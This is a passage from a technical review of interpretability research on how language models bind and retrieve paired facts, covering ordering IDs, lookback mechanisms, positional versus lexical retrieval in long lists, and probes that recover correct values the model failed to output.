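An ordering ID is abstract in that it doesn't depend on the particular name or the exact token position, and it can link a name to a country several words away. But the text's order seems to determine it, so it is less free than a variable in a computer program. When Dai and colleagues rewrote their prompts so that the objects and boxes had no relation to each other and were just "scattered around", the direction still encoded their order almost as strongly. The model can use the ID to match related items, but the ID alone doesn't record that the coffee is in the box.

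Suppose a bank's prompt lists Ann and Ben, then accounts 4471 and 4417, and adds that the accounts are in reverse order. A model that matched names to accounts only by their places in the lists would give Ann the wrong account. In the main tasks of both studies, names and contents come in matching order, so the results do not show whether a model would correct its indices in a case like this. However, when several objects shared a box, an object and its own box still tended to have closer values along the direction than other pairs did, which hints that a model might.

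The same three researchers later found a two-dimensional version of the index. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses texts of several sentences that give several facts about each person or object, such as where someone was born and where they live now. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors at the answer words formed a grid, with one axis for the order of the people and the other for the order of the relations. When the researchers moved an answer's vector around the grid, the model scored that answer highest while the vector was in its own cell. Distorting the vectors along the grid's axes reduced accuracy substantially, while distorting them along random directions had little effect.

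This suggests that an agent could act on the wrong thing in two ways. If it needs Ann's account number, an error along one axis would give it Ben's account number, while an error along the other would give it a different detail about Ann, such as her phone number.

Order also explains only part of retrieval. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that retrieval by order works well for short lists and at the ends of long ones, but is unreliable in the middle of long lists.

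### Lookbacks: a pointer meets an address

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole process by which Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets from an index to a word, which none of the work above explains. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To answer a question such as what Carla believes the cup contains, the model has to match both the character and the container.

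A *lookback* starts when the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier token next to some content that may be needed later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the token that will need the content. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and brings back the payload. In this story the model does this twice:

1. The vectors at "Carla" and "cup" come to carry ordering IDs, which mark the second character and the second container. These IDs affect the answer from these tokens in layers 20 to 34.
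2. The vector at "coffee" receives copies of both IDs, which form the address. It also has an ordering ID of its own, for the second drink, which is the payload. Both are there in layers 33 to 38.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup again. By layer 34, copies of their ordering IDs have reached the last token, where they form the pointer.
4. Attention at the last token matches the pointer with the address at "coffee" and brings back the payload, "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the *binding lookback*.
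5. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds "second drink" but not yet the word "coffee". "Second drink" now serves as a new pointer.
6. Between layers 52 and 56, attention matches this pointer with the same ordering ID at "coffee" and copies the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*.

The matching is ordinary attention. If $r_t$ is the residual stream at the last token and $r_s$ the stream at an earlier one, the weight that an attention head gives to the earlier token is

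$$\alpha_{t\to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)\cdot(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the model learned in training and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The pointer is part of $r_t$ and the address is part of $r_s$. They do not have to be identical, since the weight is large whenever $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn them into vectors that point the same way. This would also explain how a name and its country can match in Feng and Steinhardt's account while carrying different tag vectors.

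The best evidence that the last token's vector carries a drink's position before it carries the word itself comes from a patching experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. The answer to the first story was coffee, its second drink, and the answer to the second was tea, its first drink. They copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first. After layer 56, the patch made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, because the vector already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so the vector must have carried "first drink". A vector carrying the word "tea" would have made the model answer "tea", and one carrying Carla's name would have left the answer as "coffee".

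The researchers also tested whether the pointer and the address come from the same source by swapping the ordering IDs at the characters and containers. When they let the model recompute everything that followed, the answer usually stayed the same, because the pointer and the address had changed together. When they held the drinks' vectors fixed, the addresses didn't change, so the new pointer led to the other drink and the answer changed.

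A model might learn such an indirect method because it processes the story before the question. It cannot prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can store an address with each item in case a question asks about it. When a story says that one character can see the other, a further lookback seems to bring in what the observed character did, though Prakash and colleagues are less sure what its payload is.

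The same mechanism appeared in Qwen2.5-14B, including when the stories had three characters, and in Llama-3.1-405B, which is far larger than the models in most such experiments. On an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B showed similar stages at similar layers, but stored the ordering information in different directions of the vector. The model seems to repeat the same procedure in different settings without always representing the information in the same way. Feng and Steinhardt's tags transferred between tasks more easily, but their tasks were more alike.

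Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the experiments show how retrieval succeeds but not why it fails. They do suggest where to look for the cause of a failure. If the vector at "coffee" carries the wrong address, the model has made a formation error. If the address is right but the pointer leads to the other drink, it has made a retrieval error. The choice of layer also matters when researchers look for a binding that the model holds but doesn't use. A probe for the word "coffee" at the last token could fail at layer 45 even though the model had already selected the right drink, because at that layer the selection is represented as "second drink".

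### Learning to follow a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch to see how binding develops. Their task uses programs like this one:

```
k = 7
m = 3
p = k
r = m
t = p
#t:
```

The last line is a query for the value of t. To find it, the model has to follow t to p, p to k and k to 7, while ignoring m and r. The actual programs had 16 assignments before the query, and the chains had one to four links. The model had 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers, and it was trained on 450,000 programs.

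The model learned in three stages. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had found two shortcuts: giving the number on the first line, and giving the number on the second line if there was one. These often worked because long chains tend to begin near the top of a program. In the last stage, accuracy rose above 99.9%. Training runs from six different random starts went through the same stages.

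To see how the trained model got its answers, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched the resulting vectors into the original run. The number moved from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next in the chain, mostly in layers 6 to 9, and then to the question. One attention head handled two successive links, so the model partly reused the same components. The vectors kept the variable's name and its value in separate parts. Exchanging only the value part changed the model's answer as expected in 92% of cases, and exchanging only the name part did so in 87%.

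The model generalized beyond its training examples. When Wu and colleagues left 10% of the combinations of variables and numbers out of training, it did about as well on programs that contained them. It also followed chains of up to 13 links, although it had never seen more than four, as long as the answer wasn't on the first two lines. But the account of the mechanism is incomplete. The model has only 12 layers, so it can't follow 13 links by using a new layer for each one, and in four-link programs the patching signal disappeared partway along the chain.

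The general method replaced the second-line shortcut, which faded during training, but not the first-line shortcut. In programs with the answer on line 1, an early patch at the last token still changed the output more than 80% of the time at the end of training. The remaining shortcut reduced accuracy on programs of a different length from those in training. The model did well on programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model was probably failing on programs that its general method could have solved. A model that is capable of binding can therefore still give a wrong answer because of a shortcut, and patching only the cases that need the general method would miss this.

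Wu and colleagues also tried to read every variable's value from the vector at the end of each line. A linear probe was right for 31% of the variables that had a value, and got the whole table of values right 9% of the time. They conclude that the model tracks only what it needs and does not keep a complete table. The probe may also have done poorly because it was applied at the line breaks, while the patching experiments had located the values at the right-hand sides of the assignments. If each line keeps its own pairing, no single vector has to contain the table.

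### Tags, pointers and products

In Feng and Steinhardt's edits, swapping the tags swapped the answers, which is the main prediction of shared-tag theories. Between layers 34 and 52, the last token holds "second drink" but not yet "coffee", which fits pointer theories, in which the position comes before the content. The two theories describe the same process, in which the tag is a position in an order and attention uses that position to find the content.

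The evidence on tensor products is less clear. Smolensky proposed binding by multiplication, but Feng and Steinhardt found binding by addition, which alone cannot bind several pairs in one vector. If a model added the vectors for Ann, Ben, 4417, 4471 and their tags, the total would be the same whichever account belonged to whom. Addition works in a transformer because each name and number has its own vector at a separate token. This separation keeps the pairs distinct, as multiplication does in Smolensky's proposal.

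The edits do not fully rule out multiplication even at a single token. In a tensor product, changing the tag on content $a$ from $r_0$ to $r_1$ changes the vector by

$$a \otimes (r_1 - r_0)$$

This depends on the content, so one fixed difference vector should not work for every country. A difference averaged over many countries might still be close enough, because countries resemble each other. But differences taken from prompts about food or coloured shapes also worked fairly well, and resemblance is less likely to explain that, so addition is the better explanation here.

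Products may matter more at tokens that have to summarise a whole sentence. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) took sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and fitted tensor products to the vectors at the full stop. The fit explained over 60% of the variation in three open language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, and over 90% in models built to represent sentences as vectors. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to read who did what to whom almost perfectly from three models' residual streams. Tensor products predict both results, but other encodings could also produce them. Zhang and McCoy's fit ends with a linear map, and if the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, that map can give "actor as subject" a vector unrelated to the one for "actor as object". A good fit then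 shows only that the sentence's vector is roughly a sum with one term for each filler-role pair.

These results also bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to connectionists. A transformer with pointers, addresses and variables looks a good deal like a conventional symbol-processing computer, but Wu and colleagues' model learned to work this way from examples, and it kept a crude shortcut alongside the learned method. Its architecture doesn't guarantee correct binding, so it could still fail in the unsystematic ways that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind should not.

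Smolensky's prediction that similar roles cause retrieval errors also holds in a modified form, since Feng and Steinhardt's model confused pairs whose tags were close together. If the roles were customers' names, a model would be most likely to confuse Ann's account with Anna's. But if the roles are positions in a list, it would be most likely to confuse Ann's account with that of a customer listed next to her, whatever that customer's name is.

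## Long lists of pairs, where position is not enough

Prakash and colleagues used stories with two or three characters, and Dai and colleagues used lists of seven boxes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to twenty groups, long enough for order to become unreliable in the middle. Besides using order, the models retrieve items in two other ways, and how they combine all three suggests which mistakes to expect when retrieval fails.

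The experiments cover ten tasks. In one, each group is an object and a box, as in "the medicine is in box A". In the other nine, each group has three items, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. Nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, were tested on two of the tasks. Only two of the smaller models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7B, were tested on all ten.

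### Three ways to find a partner

Suppose a text says "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and then asks what Tim loves. Just before the model retrieves the answer, the vector at the last token could contain any of three things that lead to "tea":

- In *positional* retrieval, it contains the place of Tim's group in the list. The model goes to the fourth group and takes what is loved there.
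- In *lexical* retrieval, it contains the word in the question, "Tim". The model looks for the item whose vector carries a record of Tim.
- In *reflexive* retrieval, it contains a pointer to "tea" itself. An earlier step has already picked out the answer, and the model only has to go to that token and copy the word.

The model needs something like the pointer because each token cannot attend to later ones. The vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, who comes earlier in the sentence, so lexical retrieval can answer "What does Tim love?" It cannot answer "Who loves tea?" because the answer is at "Tim", where the model computed the vector without any information about the tea.

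Reflexive retrieval gets around this in stages. When the model first reads "tea", it stores a pointer to "Tim" at that token. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model attends to the first "tea" and retrieves the pointer. It then moves the pointer to the last token and uses it to find "Tim". In the bank example, the model can find Ann's account number by lexical retrieval, but if the records give names before numbers, it needs either a pointer or a position to find the owner of account 4417.

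Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this account in Gemma-2-2b by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When they blocked the word in the question from attending to its first mention in layers 8 to 12, accuracy on questions such as "Who loves tea?" fell to 6%. On questions that lexical retrieval can answer, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked the word in the question from attending to any item in the list in any layer. Lexical retrieval does not need this attention, because the word it searches for is already in the question.

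### One patch, four possible answers

In an ordinary run, all three methods give "tea", so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. To make the methods give different answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second prompt. It contains the sentence "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and a question about what Ann loves. They copied the last token's vector from the run on this prompt into the run on the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

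| What the model uses from the copied vector | What it finds in the original list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position "second group" | Joe and jam | jam |
| The word "Ann" | Ann and ale | ale |
| The pointer to "pie" | pie | pie |
| Nothing | Tim and tea, as before | tea |

In the third row, the copied vector might have contained the finished answer instead of a pointer, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt. To test this, the researchers changed Ann's pie to cod in the second prompt. The original list has no cod, so a pointer to it would find nothing there, but a finished answer would still come out as "cod". The model did not answer "cod". It did when they copied the vector from one layer later, which shows that it can name things missing from its prompt, so the earlier vector must have held a pointer. In a related test, models with no usable pointer relied on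 position instead, and their answers scattered around the place it indicated.

### Twenty groups

With twenty groups, position controlled the answer almost completely when the copied vector indicated the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Most of the rest came from lexical retrieval when the answer was last in its group, and from reflexive retrieval when it was first, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens.

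Some answers matched none of the three predictions. Most of these came from groups near the one the copied vector indicated, and they became rarer with distance. For example, a vector that indicated the tenth group might produce the item from the ninth or eleventh.

The 20% comes from a patch that forces the three methods to disagree, so it doesn't measure accuracy. In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same item. Gemma-2-2b answered 98% of the questions correctly before the researchers blocked any attention. When a patch made position agree with one of the other methods, the model consistently gave the item that both indicated.

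The weakness in the middle of the list grew steadily as the lists went from three groups to twenty. Longer lists also make longer prompts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter prompts with filler to the length of a twenty-group prompt. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

The likely cause is that the model's codes for middle positions are too similar. Linear probes that Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained to read a group's position easily distinguished the first and last groups, but the middle ones overlapped, and more so in longer lists. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) measured the distances directly in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Over many lists, Zhou averaged the difference between the last token's vector when the question was about one fact and its vector when the question was about another. Adding this average in a new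 list of four facts with different names made the model answer with the intended fact 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random vectors almost never did.

The codes follow the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about someone in Carol's position, the vector was closer to the usual vector for second facts than to the one for third facts in at least 96% of cases.

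In lists of eight facts, the codes for the last two were 44% as far apart as the codes for the first two in Qwen, 25% in Llama and 13% in Gemma. Zhou's added vectors worked best for facts whose codes were far from their neighbours. The shrinking distances explain why the first item is easy to retrieve, but they are a weaker explanation of why position works so well at the end of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' longer lists. In Zhou's lists, the improvement at the end was slight.

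### How the three methods combine

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise their results in a formula. If the copied vector indicates group $i_P$ by position, group $i_L$ by the word in the question and group $i_R$ by the pointer, then the score of the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

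The first term is a bell curve centred on the indicated position, so nearby groups also gain some score. Its width, σ, varies with the position, and the fitted curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. The weights $w$ set how much each method counts.

To fit the formula, they ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of three positions in a list of twenty, and averaged the probability the model assigned to each item. They compared these averages with the formula's probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions. In Gemma-2-2b, the full formula scored 0.95 on combinations not used in the fitting. The paper reports this as "95% agreement", which measures the similarity between average distributions, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts correctly.

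A version that put all the probability on the indicated position scored 0.44. Giving every item the same probability scored higher, at 0.50, because it never puts all the probability on a wrong item. Keeping all three methods but replacing the bell curve with a single sharp peak gave about 0.85, so the curve's spread is an important part of the account. Removing the lexical term made almost no difference when the answer came first in its group, but reduced the score to 0.75 when it came last. Removing the reflexive term produced the reverse pattern. The full formula fitted Qwen2.5-7B about as well, at 0.92 to 0.95. The researchers fitted it to only these two models.

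### Longer texts and newer models

Real documents often have other text between their facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time, and tested Gemma-2-2b again on the boxes task. The balance between the methods barely changed at first, even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, lexical retrieval weakened and the model relied more on the position signal, even though that signal was also becoming more blurred. At 10,000 tokens, there was almost no usable position signal in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The signal remained stronger in the second half.

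They suggest this could explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts, a problem Nelson Liu and colleagues called "lost in the middle". That is plausible, but the test used one small model, and its filler contained nothing that could compete with the pairs, whereas a real bank record would contain many other names and numbers.

The balance also depends on how a model is built. Many models, including LLaMA, encode position with a rotation called rotary position encoding. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the patching test on 22 open models. In all thirteen that use the standard rotation in every layer, position accounted for more answers than either other method, though sometimes only narrowly. Lexical or reflexive retrieval accounted for the most answers in all nine newer models that change the rotation or drop it in some layers, including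 Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

To test whether the encoding itself caused this, Enouen and Galhotra compared 665-million-parameter models that differed only in how attention and position worked. Limiting half the layers to a short stretch of text did not reduce the use of position. Also removing the rotation from the other half, which could see the whole text, lowered the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. A linear probe could then read an item's place in the list 83% of the time, compared with 95% in the standard model, but it could still read which object belonged to the item 99% of the time.

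The 20% figure applies to particular models and prompts, because training and prompting also affect the results. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that models trained only on text relied mainly on position in lists of up to eight objects, while models trained with images matched the contents directly. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models similarly confused neighbouring boxes when a story described objects being removed from them, but did so much less when the prompt began with two worked examples.

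### Which errors to expect

To illustrate the formula with invented scores, suppose Ann is tenth in the bank's list of twenty customers. The position signal gives her account a score of 2.0 and the accounts on either side 1.8 each. If we ignore the other seventeen, position alone gives Ann's account a probability of only 38%. If lexical retrieval adds 3.0 to her account's score, the probability rises to 92%.

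Suppose the eleventh customer is called Anna, and her name gets 2.0 of those points for partly matching the question. The probability of closing Anna's account becomes 22%. If she were far down the list, where position adds no points, it would be about 4%. The account most likely to be closed by mistake belongs to a customer who is both close to Ann in the list and similar in name. The fitted formula has no term for partial matches, so giving Anna points for her name extends it beyond what Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested.

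Their experiments directly measure confusion between neighbours, but only in patched runs, so it is an inference that ordinary mistakes should follow the same pattern. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found such a pattern without patching, though in a different task. Fifteen models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters read a series of letters and had to report whether each one matched the letter two places earlier. When the matching letter was one or three places back, the models wrongly reported a match in a median of 79% of cases, compared with 4% for other letters that did not match.

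But blurred positions do not seem to have caused these errors. In the median model, a linear probe identified 95% of the false matches as being in the wrong place, so the model did not use position information that was available. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads hardly helped, but partly erasing the identity of the competing letters improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons. Confusion between neighbours can therefore have more than one cause, and an agent that closes the account listed next to Ann's may still represent her position accurately.

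The prediction that models make the most errors on middle items is also partly an inference. The patching experiments show that the position signal is weaker for those items, but they don't measure how often an unpatched model answers wrongly as a result. Lexical and reflexive retrieval may fully compensate unless something weakens them too.

The effect of list length has more direct support. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave twelve open models of up to 3 billion parameters lists of names and tasks, and measured recall without editing the models' internals. Recall fell gradually as the lists grew. The list length at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised that length by about three-quarters. This estimate is based on eleven models from four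 families. On a coarser measure, the Pythia models hardly improved between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. These curves show how often recall fails, but not whether the wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs.

People's swap errors show the same two tendencies. In *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, Bays (2016) estimated that swap errors rose from under 2% of answers with two items to 37% with eight, and that the item people reported by mistake was most likely to be the one nearest the marked position.

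Enouen and Galhotra tested how similar names affect their 665-million-parameter models. They scattered four keys through a long text, each made of four hyphenated words and paired with a seven-digit number, and asked for the number paired with one of them. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the model with standard rotation was right 97% of the time when the keys had no words in common and 71% when they shared three of their four words. The model that relied less on position fell from 88% to 53%. In a version with longer texts, most of both models' wrong answers were numbers paired with the other keys. This supports the prediction about Ann and Anna, and it suggests that designs that rely less on position may be more prone to such mix-ups. So far the evidence comes from very small models.

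In the extreme case, several pairs share the same name. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a list in which each of 46 keys received a new value between 3 and 400 times, and asked for the latest value of each key. Because a key matches all of its values equally well, the model must also use their order. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and most errors were values that had since been replaced. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models. The same decline appeared when Wang and Sun kept prompt length constant, and telling the models to ignore the old values helped only a little.

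The tests included GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models from mid-2025, so this kind of interference is not limited to small open models, though current systems may resist it better. If Ann's account number has changed several times and all the old numbers are still in the context, the bank's agent might act on an account that is no longer hers.

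## Values a model still holds when it reports the wrong one

An agent that acts on one of Ann's old account numbers may no longer represent the new one, or it may still represent the new number but use the old one anyway. Karim and colleagues (February 2026) and Ravulapalli and colleagues (September) tested directly for the second possibility. Both groups collected prompts on which a model gave the wrong value, then tried to read the right value from the model's internal vectors at the end of the question.

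### Wrong answers and non-answers

Karim and colleagues used two main tasks. In the first, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with the same amount of filler after each, and asks for the value of KEY1. In the second, the prompt gives one key three values in turn, again with filler after each, and asks for the first value. The main tests used open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

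To sort the errors, they compare the logits at the point where the value should appear. Each prompt has a set $C$ of about 50 candidate words, including the right value $V$. If $z(x)$ is the logit of token $x$, the two margins are

$$\mathrm{GateGap} = \max_{v\in C} z(v) - \max_{x\notin C} z(x)$$

$$\mathrm{ValueGap} = z(V) - \max_{v\in C,\ v\neq V} z(v)$$

The gate margin is positive when the top-scoring token is a candidate, and the value margin is positive when the right value outscores every other candidate. Suppose the right value is "apple", which scores 7, while "banana" scores 8.5 and a comma scores 6. The gate margin is 2.5, so the model outputs a candidate, but the value margin is −1.5, so it outputs the wrong one. If the comma scored 9 instead, the gate margin would be −0.5 and the model would output a comma.

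Karim and colleagues report that 65% to 100% of the errors in the first task were wrong candidates, and the rest were non-answers. Their results also include a figure below that range, 60% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The 100% comes from Gemma-2-2B, which made only about four errors in 800 prompts.

The split also depends heavily on the filler. In these tests, the filler repeated the competing value, "banana", 12 times. When the filler was a single repeated token instead, Qwen2.5-3B did even worse at a distance of 256 tokens (3% correct instead of 11%), but only 21% of its errors were wrong candidates. At 1,024 tokens, none were. The model mostly gave a wrong value when the text kept repeating one, and an agent whose log repeatedly mentions Ben's account is in a similar position.

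### What to compare the 74% with

Karim and colleagues then trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's last-layer vectors at the end of the prompt, and tested it on prompts where the model had named a wrong candidate. At 256 tokens in the first task, the probe gave the right value 74% of the time. They give chance accuracy as 2%, because there are about 50 candidates.

However, 48 of those candidates are extra words added for scoring, and the prompt assigns only two values. A probe that detected those two words and guessed between them would be right half the time without any information about which key each word belongs to, so 50% is the fairer comparison for a claim about binding. The actual probe still beats 50%, and with about 200 errors in the test, this is unlikely to be luck.

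The other results don't pass this stricter test. At 512 tokens, the probe was right 39% of the time. In the second task, which assigns three values, the equivalent baseline is 33%, and the probe scored 35% at 256 tokens and 12% at 512. A probe could get these scores by detecting, imperfectly, which words were assigned, with no information about the pairing. The scores don't show that the pairing had disappeared, however, because the probe had only 400 training examples for about 50 words and may have been a poor detector.

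Even the 74% could come from something other than the pairing. In the first task, the question is about the first key, and the filler repeats only the wrong value. A probe could therefore succeed by picking the value that came first, or the one that appeared only once. Asking about KEY2 in the same prompts would help rule this out, but Karim and colleagues report no such test.

A better argument that these are retrieval errors doesn't depend on a probe. At each token, the model can attend only to that token and earlier ones, so the vectors at "KEY1 = apple" are the same whatever text follows. Qwen2.5-3B answered 99.9% of the questions correctly with 128 tokens of the filler that repeats "banana", and none correctly with 1,024. The model must have represented the pairing well enough in the short prompts, and it computes the same vectors at those words in the long ones. The pairing was therefore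 still available there, but the model didn't use it in its answer. This rules out a formation error, but it doesn't show that the right value had reached the end of the prompt, where the probe was applied.

Activation patching also suggests that the failure happens late. Karim and colleagues paired prompts that differed only in their filler, and copied the output of one component at a time from a successful run into a failing one. Patching the best single attention layer recovered 18% of the lost margin between the right value and its competitor in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2b-it. Patching the MLP in Qwen's last layer made the margin worse, which counts against their conclusion that late MLPs corrupt the binding.

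### Eight pairs and sixteen models

Ravulapalli and colleagues designed a test with a stricter baseline. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight task words, adds 64 random tokens, and asks which task goes with one of the nouns. An answer counts as correct if the right task has the highest logit among 25 possible task words, so non-answers don't enter the results. They ran the test three times on each of 16 open models, with newly drawn pairs in every prompt. For each run, they trained the probe on 200 prompts, chose the layer using another 200, and reported results on 200 more.

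A probe that detected only which tasks were present would be right 12.5% of the time. On the prompts that the models got wrong, the actual probe beat this baseline by an average of 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). Its accuracy ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B, with a median of 29%, and it beat the baseline in 12 of the 14 models with enough errors to measure.

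These results are easier to interpret than the 74% because of a control that changes only the name in the question. The researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. The probe's reading followed the question more often than the baseline in 15 of the 16 models, though only slightly more often in the weakest of them. The exception was Pythia-410M, which also showed no sign of held pairings on its errors. The average margin across all 16 models was 37.1 points. This control included prompts that the models answered correctly, where a probe could read off the model's upcoming answer. That could not explain the probe's success on the wrong answers, because a probe that copied the model's choice would be wrong on all of them.

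The probe applies a fixed linear map to one vector, so it also cannot find the answer itself by looking up a noun in a list that changes with every prompt. When it reliably reads the right task, the model must already have brought information about that task to the end of the question. In some of these errors, then, the model seems to have retrieved the right content along with wrong content that outweighed it. Similarly, Smolensky's memory returned A + 1.2B, which contained Ann's account but was closer to the other one.

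### What a successful probe leaves open

The standard objection to probes is that they may find information the model never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this problem to researchers training the probe separately, after they have trained the model.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the objection by erasing information from BERT, an early language model from Google, and checking whether it could still predict words. A probe identified where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Another probe identified broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, with 92% accuracy, and erasing that information reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Erasing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%. BERT therefore depended on the part-of-speech information at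 that stage but not on the phrase boundaries, although probes could easily read both.

More recent experiments support the objection. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the vectors of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the vectors into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each vector using only a few features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision transformers that count objects, some late vectors contained a readable count but no longer affected the answer. Some middle-layer vectors did affect the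 answer, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still treat the objection as standard and say that a probe alone generally gives no usable understanding of how a model works.

The objection applies a little differently to wrong answers. If a model gave the wrong task, everyone can agree that it didn't use the right one properly, but the phrase "held but unused" is disputed. It suggests that the right value was in the model and was lost before the output, but the value may have reached the output scores and ranked second.

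*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, shows this with a small example. Suppose there are two possible answers, each right half the time. The model always gives the first a score of 0. It gives the second a score of −1 when the second is right and −2 when the first is right, so it always picks the first. A probe of the internal state can identify the right answer on every error, but so can anyone who looks at the scores and knows that −1 means the second is right. No information has been lost, and the only fault is that the scores are biased against the second answer.

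Researchers trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's final vector and another on its scores for the candidate answers. On the model's errors, the first was right 14% of the time and the second 18%. Neither clearly beat the 17% expected from guessing among the six pairs in the prompt, so the comparison is little evidence of where the information goes. In a separate test, six models tracked a variable's value through a Python program. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often recover the right value, but it never did better than the model's own scores. The right value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases.

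A monitor could compare the probe's reading with the model's answer and treat disagreement as a warning. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC for disagreement was 0.079 higher than for the model's own confidence, but only 0.025 higher than for a measure of how spread out the answer probabilities were, a difference that could be due to chance. Measuring that spread requires the probabilities of the possible answers but not the model's internal vectors.

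### Repairs inside the model

If a model holds the right pairing, it may be possible to correct its answer without supplying that answer from outside. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried this by steering the model from the task it had named, $e$, towards the task the probe had read, $\hat c$:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the vector at the end of the question, $\mu$ is the average vector for each task in the training prompts, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the probe agrees with the model, they make no change. The prompts had six pairs and 256 tokens of filler that resembled computer code.

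Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%. Steering towards the probe's reading corrected 10% to 67% of a model's errors, whereas a random push of the same size corrected 2% to 18%, so the direction of the push mattered.

The repair also turned between 3% and 36% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model, because the probe sometimes misread a pairing that the model had got right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The repair corrected 52% of the model's errors and broke only 6% of its correct answers, but the model had been wrong on just 11% of the prompts, so overall accuracy rose only from 89.0% to 89.7%.

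The repair shows that the probe's readings were often right and that a change at that layer can affect the answer. It is weaker evidence about the model's ordinary computation, because steering can also insert an answer the model didn't hold. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested Pythia-1.4B after 8,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when a probe could read the right pairing on only 23% of the model's errors, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Steering towards the right answer still corrected 80% of the errors, while steering towards the probe's reading corrected 19%. So when steering towards the right answer corrects an error, that is almost no evidence that the model held the answer.

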